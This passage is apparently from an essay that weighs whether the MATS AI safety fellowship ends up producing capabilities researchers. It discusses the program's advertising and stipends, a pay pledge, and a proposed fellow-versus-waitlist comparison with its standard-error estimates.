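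Even so, the filters seem to have worked less well than Kidd expected. He thought it very unlikely that MATS would produce even one to five capabilities researchers per round. If about 10% of alumni now do capabilities work, a round the size of that summer's, with 60 fellows, would produce about six.

MATS has also started advertising more widely. For summer 2023, it added a Twitter post and mentions on the channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. By January 2026 it was sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution, whose notes for the Kidd interview included a MATS advertisement addressed to "AI builders". Wider advertising could bring in experienced engineers who would otherwise have done capabilities work, which would be a large benefit. It also makes it more important to select motivated applicants, because fewer applicants will already know and care about safety.

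Low stipends can discourage people who are only interested in money from applying, but they don't stop alumni from later accepting a lab's offer of several times as much. The Future of Life Institute's half-pay pledge for doctoral fellows did address later job offers, and because it also covered safety jobs, it addressed the employer's incentives as well as the type of work. Few programs could ask for such a pledge without losing good applicants.

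Better data would show whether any of these measures work. MATS could count capabilities jobs when it compares fellows with waitlisted applicants, which would provide both of the "added" numbers in the formula. Suppose 10% of those with offers and 5% of those on the waitlist went into capabilities work. With 63 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be almost 5 percentage points, about as large as the difference. Combining six rounds would reduce the standard error to about 2 points and give MATS a roughly 75% chance of detecting the difference. In the meantime, MATS could publish how many alumni work on pretraining, products and safety at each lab.
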